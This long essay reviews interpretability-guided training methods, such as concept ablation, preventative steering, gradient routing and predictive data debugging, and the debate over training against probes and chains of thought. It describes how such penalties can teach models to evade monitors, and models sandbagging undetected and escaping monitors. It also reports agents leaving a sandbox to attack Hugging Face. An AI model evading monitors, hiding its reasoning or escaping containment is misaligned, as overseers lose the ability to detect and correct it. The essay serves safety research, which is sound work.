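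This formula looks almost the same as the one for the gradient, but it affects more of the model. When a developer edits only the gradient, later layers still receive the pirate information and can learn to use it more. With this formula, they don't receive it during training, so training can't reward them for relying on it. The developer has to supply the direction, for instance from a sparse autoencoder, but doesn't have to label the fine-tuning data.

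The model can still learn pirate speech despite the ablation, because pirate speech lowers the loss as much as before and later layers can learn it without using p. Ablation should therefore work best when the chosen directions cover most of what the model can use to represent the concept, and when the data would be easy to fit without the concept.

### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

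Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training. The direction is a persona vector, which represents a character trait such as flattery. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can obtain one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. They collect hidden states from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtract the averages:

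persona vector = average hidden state with the trait − average hidden state without it

They do this at several layers and keep the vector from the layer where adding it changes the model's behaviour most. Subtracting the vector from a finished model's hidden states suppresses the trait. According to the textbook, adding it during fine-tuning means the model doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data.

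For example, suppose 90% of the fine-tuning texts use pirate speech and the model uses it 10% of the time. To match the data, the odds of pirate speech must rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. If the added vector already produces that increase, the loss does not push the parameters toward more or less pirate speech. Once the developer removes the vector, the model should go back to using pirate speech about 10% of the time. If the vector is too weak, the model would still learn part of the trait, and if it is too strong, training would make the model use pirate speech less than it did before.

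The developer needs a description of the trait and contrasting responses, which a language model can write. The fine-tuning data need no labels.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on Llama-3.1-8B. They followed a public two-stage training recipe. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the "chosen" answer more probable relative to the "rejected" one. Both stages use data from Dolci, the public dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models.

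The researchers poisoned the data with an unwanted trait. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the first-stage prompts to show the trait, and for 5% of the second-stage prompts they wrote pairs in which only the chosen answer showed it. The traits they tested were cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality, overconfidence and "goblin weave", a habit of bringing up goblins. The model poisoned with goblin weave mentioned goblins in about half its responses to one set of test prompts. Steering with the trait's vector during training substantially reduced the traits compared with the poisoned model, and so did inoculation prompting, but the size of the reduction varied by trait.

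This is a favourable test, because the researchers knew which trait they had added and built a vector for it. Steering did worse on a problem already in the data. Preference training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, so Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering on the chosen answers. They then added the refusal vector to the trained model at various strengths, measured how often it refused, and found that the vector had become less effective. Recomputing the vector from the trained model helped only partly.

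Their explanation is that the data taught the opposite of what they were trying to amplify, so training counteracted the steering. Adding the refusal vector on the rejected answers, some of which were refusals of harmful requests, worked better. The vector then accounts for the refusal, so training puts less pressure on the model to weaken its own tendency to refuse. Whether backpropagation counteracts steering can therefore depend on whether the steering is applied to the chosen or the rejected answer.

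### Choosing where a capability goes

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the model learn the unwanted material but control which part of the network learns it. Each training example comes with a mask m for certain activations, usually 1 or 0:

activation passed on = m × activation + (1 − m) × fixed copy of the activation

The copy has the same value as the activation, so the mask doesn't change the model's prediction. It affects only learning, because no gradient passes through the copy. The gradient flows as usual where m is 1 and stops where m is 0. If, on texts about viruses, the developer sets the mask to 1 for a small group of neurons and to 0 for the other neurons in the same layers, knowledge about viruses should collect in that group. Deleting the group should then remove the knowledge.

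Cloud and colleagues tried this while pretraining a model with 700 million parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "COVID", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 feed-forward dimensions in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those dimensions and repaired the damage with 32 steps of training on general text. They then trained the model for 20 steps on two texts from a benchmark of hazardous biology to see how much knowledge would return.

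| Test text | Loss before deletion | Loss after deletion | Lowest loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General educational text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion itself raised the loss on general text slightly more than on biology, so it was not selective. A selective effect appeared only after retraining, when the model's average probability for the correct token was about 17% lower than at the start on hazardous biology and about 3% lower on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation made little difference, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

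The remaining effect is modest, though Cloud and colleagues call the results striking. Part of it may come from the repair, which used general text for 32 steps and just two biology texts for 20 steps. A higher loss on biology texts also doesn't show that the model could no longer give dangerous help.

A better argument for routing is that it can work when labels are incomplete. In a smaller experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict the 20% that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When they labelled only some of those stories, deleting the routed neurons raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering out the labelled stories and training from scratch did. With complete labels, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting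 other stories, in proportion to how much data they routed.

The researchers attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates neurons for forests in the routed region. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories and reduce the model's errors on them, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. A third model supports this account. In that model, they routed only the token "California" to one entry of the hidden state, and after training that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

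Incomplete labels can also teach a model to behave well only when someone is checking. Cloud and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward differed between the diamond and the ghost in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares this applied to. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost where the reward would penalise it and went to nearby ghosts elsewhere. With routing, the two behaviours developed in separate modules, and the researchers could use the diamond module alone. With labels for 5% of squares, routing did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels. The grid had only 25 squares, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model still behaves coherently after part of it is removed, which won't always happen.

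The three methods act at different stages and need different preparation:

| Method | Stage | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | A direction for the concept |
| Preventative steering | Fine-tuning, including preference training | Contrasting responses, with and without the trait |
| Gradient routing | Pretraining for language models, reinforcement learning in the grid world | Labels for some tokens, documents or episodes |

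### Predicting what a dataset will teach

All three methods require someone to know in advance what the model shouldn't learn. Goodfire's June 2026 post, *Predictive Data Debugging*, presents a way to find out. In the full paper, Bhalla and colleagues looked for unintended lessons in Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs before training on them.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B, after the first training stage, over both answers in each pair and used a sparse autoencoder to record the active features. They grouped features that tend to be active together, because a single feature can be too narrow to correspond to a behaviour. They also grouped pairs whose answers cover similar topics, without regard to which answer was chosen. For a group of features on one pair, the preference signal is then

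signal = share of the features active in the chosen answer − share active in the rejected answer

The last step compares the average signal inside a group of pairs with the average outside it. Without this comparison, raters could appear to prefer most features just because the chosen answers were longer. The researchers kept only results that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

A second version starts from the prompts, because the same change in the answers can be good or bad depending on what the user asked. If the chosen answers contain more refusals than the rejected ones, the model may learn to refuse dangerous requests, or harmless ones.

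To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the pairs and compared its responses before and after training. The first version's predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (an R² of 0.9), while the second version's explained 58%. The researchers expected the second version to do worse because its groups of prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

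The figure of 0.9 is impressive, but it measures less than it may seem to. The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so both would miss any behaviour it had no features for. The test prompts came from Dolci too. DPO directly trains a model to prefer the chosen answers, so features more common in those answers should become more common in the model's own. Goodfire argues that its method measures what training will teach, whereas a language model reading the data would have to guess, but the two R² values don't test that comparison.

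The behaviours it found are more persuasive. One group of pairs taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the user presented them as fiction, and models did become easier to misuse after training. In other groups, the chosen answers praised users for nonsensical physics or supplied links on sensitive subjects. The trained model gave more links, and nearly all of them were invented. Another group involved requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers contained the scene, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

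Nobody would have thought to test for the fish stories, so they are good evidence that the method can find unexpected problems. But Bhalla and colleagues selected these cases as some of the most interesting, and a few striking successes don't show how often a prediction fails.

### Changing the lesson

Knowing what a dataset teaches doesn't guarantee that one can prevent the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues tried several interventions, including filtering the data, steering during training, and reward shaping. The last of these subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

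new reward = original reward − λ × concept score

The score can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and λ sets how strongly it affects the reward. Suppose a chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and its pirate score is 4 higher. If λ is 0.25, the difference in reward disappears. If λ is 0.5, the rejected answer's reward is 1 higher, and training on the pair teaches the model to avoid pirate speech. Filtering can only remove a lesson, whereas reward shaping can also reverse or strengthen it. But reward shaping depends on the score staying accurate under training pressure, which a later section examines.

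The researchers could measure formatting objectively because a program can count bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Preference training made all of them more common. Reward shaping and filtering out individual tokens were generally best at reducing them without hurting performance on other tasks, but the results depended heavily on which tool identified the concept. An intervention against one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. For example, a linear probe for bold text acted more like a probe for heavy formatting. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because the autoencoder had split bold text across several features.

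Bhalla and colleagues tested how four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters responded to harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of these requests without making the models refuse harmless ones, and it kept much of the capability gained from preference training. This is the paper's strongest practical result because it concerns a real fault in a widely used dataset and holds across several models.

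The interventions did much less for behaviours tied to particular prompts. For four of these, the best method lowered the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links, and not for flattery about physics, the strange fan fiction, or recognising which benchmark a question came from. With the fan fiction, filtering out the offending preference pairs was not enough. The researchers found a much larger group of similar texts in the data from the first training stage, and they suspect that other preference pairs strengthened the tendency those texts had created. A correct prediction about one dataset may therefore not identify the data a developer would have to remove.

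Bhalla and colleagues attribute many of these failures to their theory's assumption that the reward is a sum of independent concepts. Flattering someone about physics involves both the subject and the flattery, and the model was already prone to flattery before preference training. Increasing λ had little effect on flattery in general, and high values made the model worse at other tasks. Playfulness, a clearly separable trait, was much easier to change. Reward shaping reliably increased it, but the model's capability fell roughly in proportion to λ.

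### The paper and the product

Goodfire's post makes stronger claims than the paper in places. Goodfire opens the post by promising to predict what reinforcement learning will amplify, but the tests used DPO, which trains on existing answers. Later, it lists reinforcement learning and online training among the stages to which it wants to extend the method. But it openly acknowledges that it did not completely remove the flattery or the invented links.

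Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created Dolci, reports that Goodfire traced part of the safety problem to individual preference pairs, and that public data and intermediate versions of the model made this possible. The article is based on Goodfire's experiments and interviews with Goodfire's researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does show that outsiders could repeat the work, which they couldn't do if the training data were secret.

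Goodfire is building these techniques into Silico, a platform for training and debugging models that it introduced in April 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 a month and says Goodfire built the platform for its own research before deciding to sell it. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments, and promises customers that they can "see inside every prediction". The published results show that the underlying methods can find some unintended lessons in a preference dataset and correct fewer of them, which doesn't support a promise that broad.

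The June post also says that Silico can write additional training data to fix problems that the interventions leave behind. A way to check in advance whether rewritten data will work is planned but not yet available.

### Problems that remain

Goodfire concedes that its tools may become outdated while a model trains. A feature's label fits the model at one point in training. As the parameters change, the feature may come to mean something else, and other parts of the model may adapt to it. A program that kept blocking the "pirate" feature could then block something harmless. Predictive data debugging largely avoids this problem by analyzing the data before preference training begins, but intentional design is supposed to guide learning throughout training.

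Long responses in reinforcement learning are also difficult, for the same reasons that written reasoning is hard to attribute. Researchers would have to interpret far more text than in a preference pair, and Goodfire says they have done only a little work on this. The problem is serious because, according to the essay, unintended lessons are hardest to anticipate in reinforcement learning.

Current methods can shape only fairly simple behaviour. Goodfire mentions broad traits such as helpfulness, verbosity and caution, along with changes to small circuits. In the long term, it wants to specify behaviours made up of many parts and have training reliably produce or remove them. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath uses the days of the week to show why separate features may not be enough for this. Models tend to represent the days together, in something like a circle, while a sparse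 autoencoder may assign each day its own feature. Someone who wants to change how a model handles days would then have to adjust each day separately as it comes up in the training data.

Goodfire also recognises the objection that tools used to train a model may no longer provide an independent check on it, and suggests reserving other tools for testing. The essay describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

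## Watching training while keeping interpretability out of the reward

Goodfire suggests reserving some interpretability tools for testing. On a stricter view, all of them should be reserved, so researchers may look inside a model as often as they like while it trains, but should not use what they find in the loss or the reward. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called training on such findings "the most forbidden technique", and people on both sides of the debate now use the phrase.

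### How a penalty can teach evasion

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2022 passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that when a developer trains against a detector of unaligned thoughts, part of the pressure favours more aligned thoughts and part favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

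An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose a model deceives the user in 100 of 1,000 answers, and a probe flags 90 of those 100 and none of the honest ones. Training makes flagged answers less probable until they disappear. If nothing else changes, 10 deceptive answers remain for every 900 honest ones, so the rate of deception has fallen from 10% to 1.1%. But the probe flags none of the remaining deceptive answers, so its readings would look the same if the model had become completely honest.

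The outcome can also be worse than this, because training reinforces some answers as well as removing others. Suppose the developer shapes the reward by subtracting a penalty based on the probe's score. Say honest answers earn a task reward of 1 and deceptive ones earn 1.5, because the deception pleases the grader. If the penalty for a flagged answer is 1, flagged deception earns 0.5, honesty earns 1 and unflagged deception earns 1.5. Training then makes the ten evasive answers more common. It can also reinforce partial evasion, since a deceptive answer that lowers the probe's score slightly earns more than one that doesn't.

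Mowshowitz states the rule in terms of an output X, the method M that produced it, and a technique T for analysing M. Developers should train only on X, because they need T to find out whether a model is misbehaving. He also calls the optimisation pressure available from T precious, and a developer can apply some of it even if the score never enters the reward. Restarting a run whenever a probe raises an alarm, for example, selects for models that don't trigger the probe. This pressure is much weaker than training on the score. Choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information and can only pick out an evasive model that arose by chance, while a reward on every answer can lead a model towards evasion step by step.

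### Training with one tool and testing with another

Researchers keep test questions out of a model's training data so that a good score is informative. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes the hope of using interpretability as a similar test set, and considers the risk of losing it the strongest concern about using interpretability in training. A commenter on his post points out that if developers train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check the hidden states that produced it. If they train on the hidden states and stop finding bad behaviour there, the hidden states may just be obfuscated, and developers have nothing further back to inspect.

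Goodfire's reply is to train with one set of tools and test with another. In the example, a second probe that catches 90% of deception regardless of what the first one catches would flag 9 of the 10 remaining answers. If it misses the same cases as the first probe, it would flag none. Two probes built from the same examples at the same layer probably miss many of the same cases, so the training and testing tools need to fail for different reasons. Researchers must also avoid using the second tool to make later decisions about training, or it gradually becomes another training tool. Goodfire still calls the idea hypothetical.

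Nanda points out that training might break linear probes but leave nonlinear ones working, or break all probes but not activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. It might also break a probe for one concept and leave the rest intact. He doesn't know which of these would happen, and thinks this is a reason to do the research.

He also doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as a test set. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and he regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, as experimental. His doubts are a fair warning against overvaluing interpretability as a check, but they also weaken the case for training on internals, because a probe too unreliable to audit a model would also make a poor reward signal.

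### What Nanda defends and what he doesn't

Nanda's argument in favour is that good behaviour can be hard to specify from the outside. A developer may want to know whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it recognised a test, and the model's hidden states may make that easier to specify. He also sees a double standard, because all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and developers accept this when the proxy is based on behaviour. He thinks nobody has established the facts that would show whether a proxy based on internals is worse.

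Nanda distinguishes several ways of using a model's internals, since they carry different risks. A developer can put a probe's score in the loss and compute gradients through the probe. Those gradients specify exactly how to change the hidden states to defeat the probe. In reinforcement learning, the developer can instead add the score to the reward without sending gradients through the probe. Nanda finds this less concerning, but a commenter expects it to be worse, because the model might learn to evade probes in general, whereas gradients through one probe would mostly defeat that probe. A later section covers the experiments on this.

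Nanda worries more about retraining the probe during the run than about keeping it fixed. A model that evades a fixed probe may still represent the concept in a form that a new probe can find. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, the model has to evade each new version, and training may produce a model that no probe can read. He adds that retraining would probably also make the method work better, so developers would have a reason to do it.

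He is most hopeful about using a model's internals to influence how it generalises. If the model can do a task only by defeating an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model could also do the task in an acceptable way, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that alternative is to learn. He cites concept ablation fine-tuning, which he worked on, as a case where this partly succeeded. He also thinks that using a probe to improve a model's coding style is unlikely to damage later tests for deception, but that using one to prevent cheating might.

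Nanda does not endorse any of this for frontier models, and says he doesn't know whether using internals to train them would do more good than harm. He thinks research now poses no immediate danger, partly because the technique would be "a massive pain" to add to the software that large laboratories use for training. When a commenter pointed out that a program could run a probe and include its output in the reward, he conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying" to add. Another commenter estimated that it would take a few days. The practical barrier is therefore lowest for including a probe's output in the reward, which is one of the disputed uses.

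Nanda's weakest answer is to an objection about the burden of proof. A commenter expects laboratories to adopt any useful technique until someone shows that it causes obfuscation, and thinks they should first have to show that it doesn't. Nanda replies that showing obfuscation would be easy and that he would probably give the project to a student. But he also wants proof either that the technique failed at its purpose or that the tool it broke was important. That standard would let a developer use a technique that breaks a tool while the tool is still immature, possibly preventing the tool from ever becoming useful.

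### A system in which the loop stays open

Byrnes accepts the argument against training language models on their internals in any straightforward way. He allows an exception for an interpretability tool thorough enough to detect every bad thought, but he thinks such a tool is unlikely. He defends a different kind of system, based on his account of the human brain.

In that account, a person can feel good or bad just from believing that a distant friend is happy or suffering. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something inside the person's model of the world, much as a probe would. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and updates beliefs using prediction errors and desires using reward. A reading of the beliefs can then affect what the person wants without directly changing those beliefs. In a language model, the same parameters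 hold both, so a penalty on a reading also changes what the tool reads.

Byrnes qualified this in February 2026. If the system already has two plans for deceiving someone and only one triggers the alarm, reward will reinforce the undetected plan if the system happens to try it, even though reward didn't create that plan. A plan that partly evades the alarm could also earn some reward and lead towards one that evades it completely. He still thinks separating beliefs from desires is less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, though he accepts that it might not work at all.

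Using the idea would require an AI system with the same separation. One commenter suggests using gradient routing so that an interpretability reward updates only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody has shown that a language model has such parameters, or that developers could create them without making the model less capable.

Another commenter proposes putting what the system learns into readable text. An automated process improves a prompt instead of changing the model's parameters, and people read the prompt after the run. They can accept it, edit it, or change the setup and start again. Their opinions don't affect the process while it runs, so the process isn't rewarded for hiding anything from them. The method works only if the prompt stays in language that people understand as well as the model does, and it can teach only what a prompt can express.

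### What checkpoints show

Developers who keep interpretability out of the reward can still apply it to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. In an early example, published in 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The model first memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new ones rose abruptly, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the finished model, which uses sines and cosines, and then measured its strength at earlier checkpoints. The algorithm had been growing gradually before accuracy rose, and accuracy rose as training removed the memorised answers.

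So a model's internals can reveal an ability before ordinary test scores do. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had already studied the finished model. Someone watching a new model for an unwanted ability wouldn't have that advantage.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to language models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used the Pythia models, each of which has 154 public checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of pretraining. At each checkpoint, they looked for circuits, where a circuit is the smallest set of attention heads, feed-forward steps and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task.

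One of their four tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The researchers ranked the connections using a form of integrated gradients, then replaced the activations on all but the top-ranked connections with those from a prompt in which Mary gives the drink. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance after this replacement.

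In the models they examined, the algorithm has three steps. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others pass on which name to avoid, and a third group promotes the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. To check whether a model still used this algorithm at another checkpoint, the researchers calculated

importance of a group of heads = effect of disabling the group ÷ effect of disabling all heads that could affect the same step

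The values were generally above 50% once the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the heads that determine the answer directly. They stayed fairly stable through the rest of training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The individual heads were less stable than the overall algorithm. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance didn't fall. A monitor that tracked only that head would have wrongly reported that the model had lost the ability. To avoid such errors, researchers have to identify the components responsible again at each checkpoint. This supports Goodfire's concern that a feature's label can become outdated during training.

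The heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in every model size, during or just before the rise in performance. But Tigges and colleagues note that circuits from early checkpoints are generally not meaningful, because the model still does badly at the task. Developers could therefore use their method to explain how an ability develops, but it would give little warning before the ability appears. Tigges and colleagues studied only simple tasks and one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms. They did not study fine-tuning, where a developer could instead track movement along a persona vector.

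The feature analysis of preference data by Bhalla and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a borderline case. Analysing the data doesn't affect the model, but filtering it based on the results changes what the model learns. The risk of evasion is lower than with a probe in the reward, because the answers in the dataset are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, and a reward that includes a probe favours those that evade the probe.

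### What developers keep out of the reward

Developers have applied this restriction mainly to the chain of thought, which anyone can read without a probe. One reason to monitor it, according to OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), is that as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found more complex ways to earn reward without doing the task properly, and the only general remedy was for people to watch for them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing companies, asks frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect this kind of monitoring, because it may be fragile.

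OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought while training reasoning models. Its graders are language models that read transcripts and produce scores for the reward. If a grader rewarded reasoning that looked aligned, a model might leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had accidentally broken this policy while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system had found the errors.

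OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. The result suggests that the chain of thought can remain useful for monitoring after some accidental grading. It provides little evidence about deliberate and sustained grading, and OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would degrade monitorability.

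Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports similar accidents at Anthropic. For its Mythos model, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6. The reward could therefore have depended on the reasoning, though this doesn't prove that it penalised particular thoughts. But the repeated errors show that a rule against grading chains of thought needs automatic checks to enforce it.

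OpenAI also uses probes to watch training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that covers all the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes on the model's activations are the first layer. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and alert a person. In September 2026 the system detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the live internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

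OpenAI also replayed records of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The test favoured the system because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in response to that attack. The September alert is better evidence because it concerned a new incident.

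In both cases, readings are useful without entering the reward. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI stops a flagged process if its teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. However, OpenAI's policy on grading concerns chains of thought, and Business Today doesn't say whether the probes' scores also stay out of the reward.

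These checks are becoming part of the decision to continue training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

### Monitorability can fall for other reasons

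Keeping graders away from the chain of thought removes only one threat to its monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring in adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, though, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text.

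To measure how well a model controls its reasoning, researchers give it an instruction to follow while it thinks, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers cut the success rate more than tenfold. OpenAI saw this as good news because a model with little control over its reasoning would have trouble disguising it.

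The newer results are much less reassuring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives these figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Instructions about its reasoning that it followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought has nothing to read in these cases, even if the developers kept interpretability out of the reward.

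In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models can control their chains of thought and how well they reason without one. Models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced it, so the effect probably depends on the model or the kind of training. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

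Architecture may already be contributing to a loss of monitorability in Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses recurrent depth, a design that runs some layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token, so that part of the reasoning is never put into words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the first report of this for causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of the design. Even so, no rule about rewards would prevent a loss of monitorability caused by architecture.

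OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought, and Financial Express reports that the company is investigating activation monitoring. This makes the dispute over probes more important. A developer who ruins a probe by training against it can still check the model's written reasoning, so the mistake becomes more serious as that reasoning becomes less informative.

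## Does an attribution report what the model used?

Monitoring a model's internals makes sense only if the readings concern something the model uses. Two tests apply to any attribution, whether computed after training or built into the model. The first is faithfulness, meaning that the attribution predicts what happens when someone changes the thing it names. The second is whether the name accurately describes that thing.

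An attribution can measure a feature's effect correctly and still mislabel the feature. Suppose it attributes 3 units of the logit for "Austin" to a feature labelled "Texas", and silencing the feature does lower the logit by 3. If the feature is also active for every other southern state, the label is too narrow, and someone relying on it would be surprised when silencing the feature changed an answer about Atlanta.

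### Explanations that ignore the model

Researchers working on images found a more basic failure, in which an attribution barely depends on what the model learned. A saliency map shades the pixels of an image by how much they mattered to a model's output, usually according to a gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether such maps depend on a trained model's parameters by replacing the parameters with random values and redrawing the maps. Some runs randomised the whole network, either at once or layer by layer, and others randomised a single layer. A method that draws nearly the same map for a random network can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

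They illustrate the idea with a linear function:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation changes whenever the parameters change. A method that traced the outlines of objects would give the same picture for any parameters, and it might look more convincing than the gradient.

Their other test compares the trained model with one trained on the same images but with shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the parameters or the training data. These two had done well on other measures of quality.

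*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much a failure proves, because the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. One possible reason is that many methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives scores of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ for the linear function. If the input is (10, 0.1), weights of (1, 3) give scores of 10 and 0.3, and random weights of (−2, 5) give −20 and 0.5. The first score is much larger in magnitude both times because x₁ is much larger than x₂. An image with one bright object on a dark background could have the same effect.

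The experimenters therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Models trained to recognise a shape or a digit produced maps that highlighted the right object and looked different from a random model's. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test. The reply is persuasive about guided backpropagation, but the test still serves its purpose. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, which is a low standard, and nobody knows what the correct map would be.

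The same caution applies to prompts. The Interpreto library multiplies gradients by inputs by default, so a token could score highly partly because the numbers in its embedding are large. Rerunning the method on a copy of the language model with randomised weights would show how much of the ranking stays the same without anything the model learned.

### Information that the model ignores

A probe can accurately detect information in a model's hidden states that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first positive when the answer is "yes" and the second positive when the prompt is in capital letters. If all later computation multiplies the second number by zero, a probe can still detect capital letters perfectly, but changing that number won't affect the output. Training the probe can't reveal that the model doesn't use the number, because the probe's loss depends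 only on whether it predicts the property correctly.

Unused information is easy to find in a language model. The token embeddings give the model facts about each token, and training generally puts no pressure on the model to erase the ones it doesn't need. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes extracted features that were in the token embeddings but that the model didn't use in its predictions. They also cite studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings. In such cases the information comes from the input, and the probe rather than the model has learned to interpret it.

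If steering along a probe's direction changes the output, it has changed something the model uses, but that may not be the property the probe is named after. Suppose that, in the probe's training data, prompts in capital letters usually have the answer "yes". The probe may then learn the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes the two numbers. Adding 5 units of that direction raises the first number by 3, which could turn a "no" into a "yes", although capital letters still have no effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed a model's decision to call a tool by steering along a probe's direction. This shows that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model ordinarily makes the decision by reading that direction.

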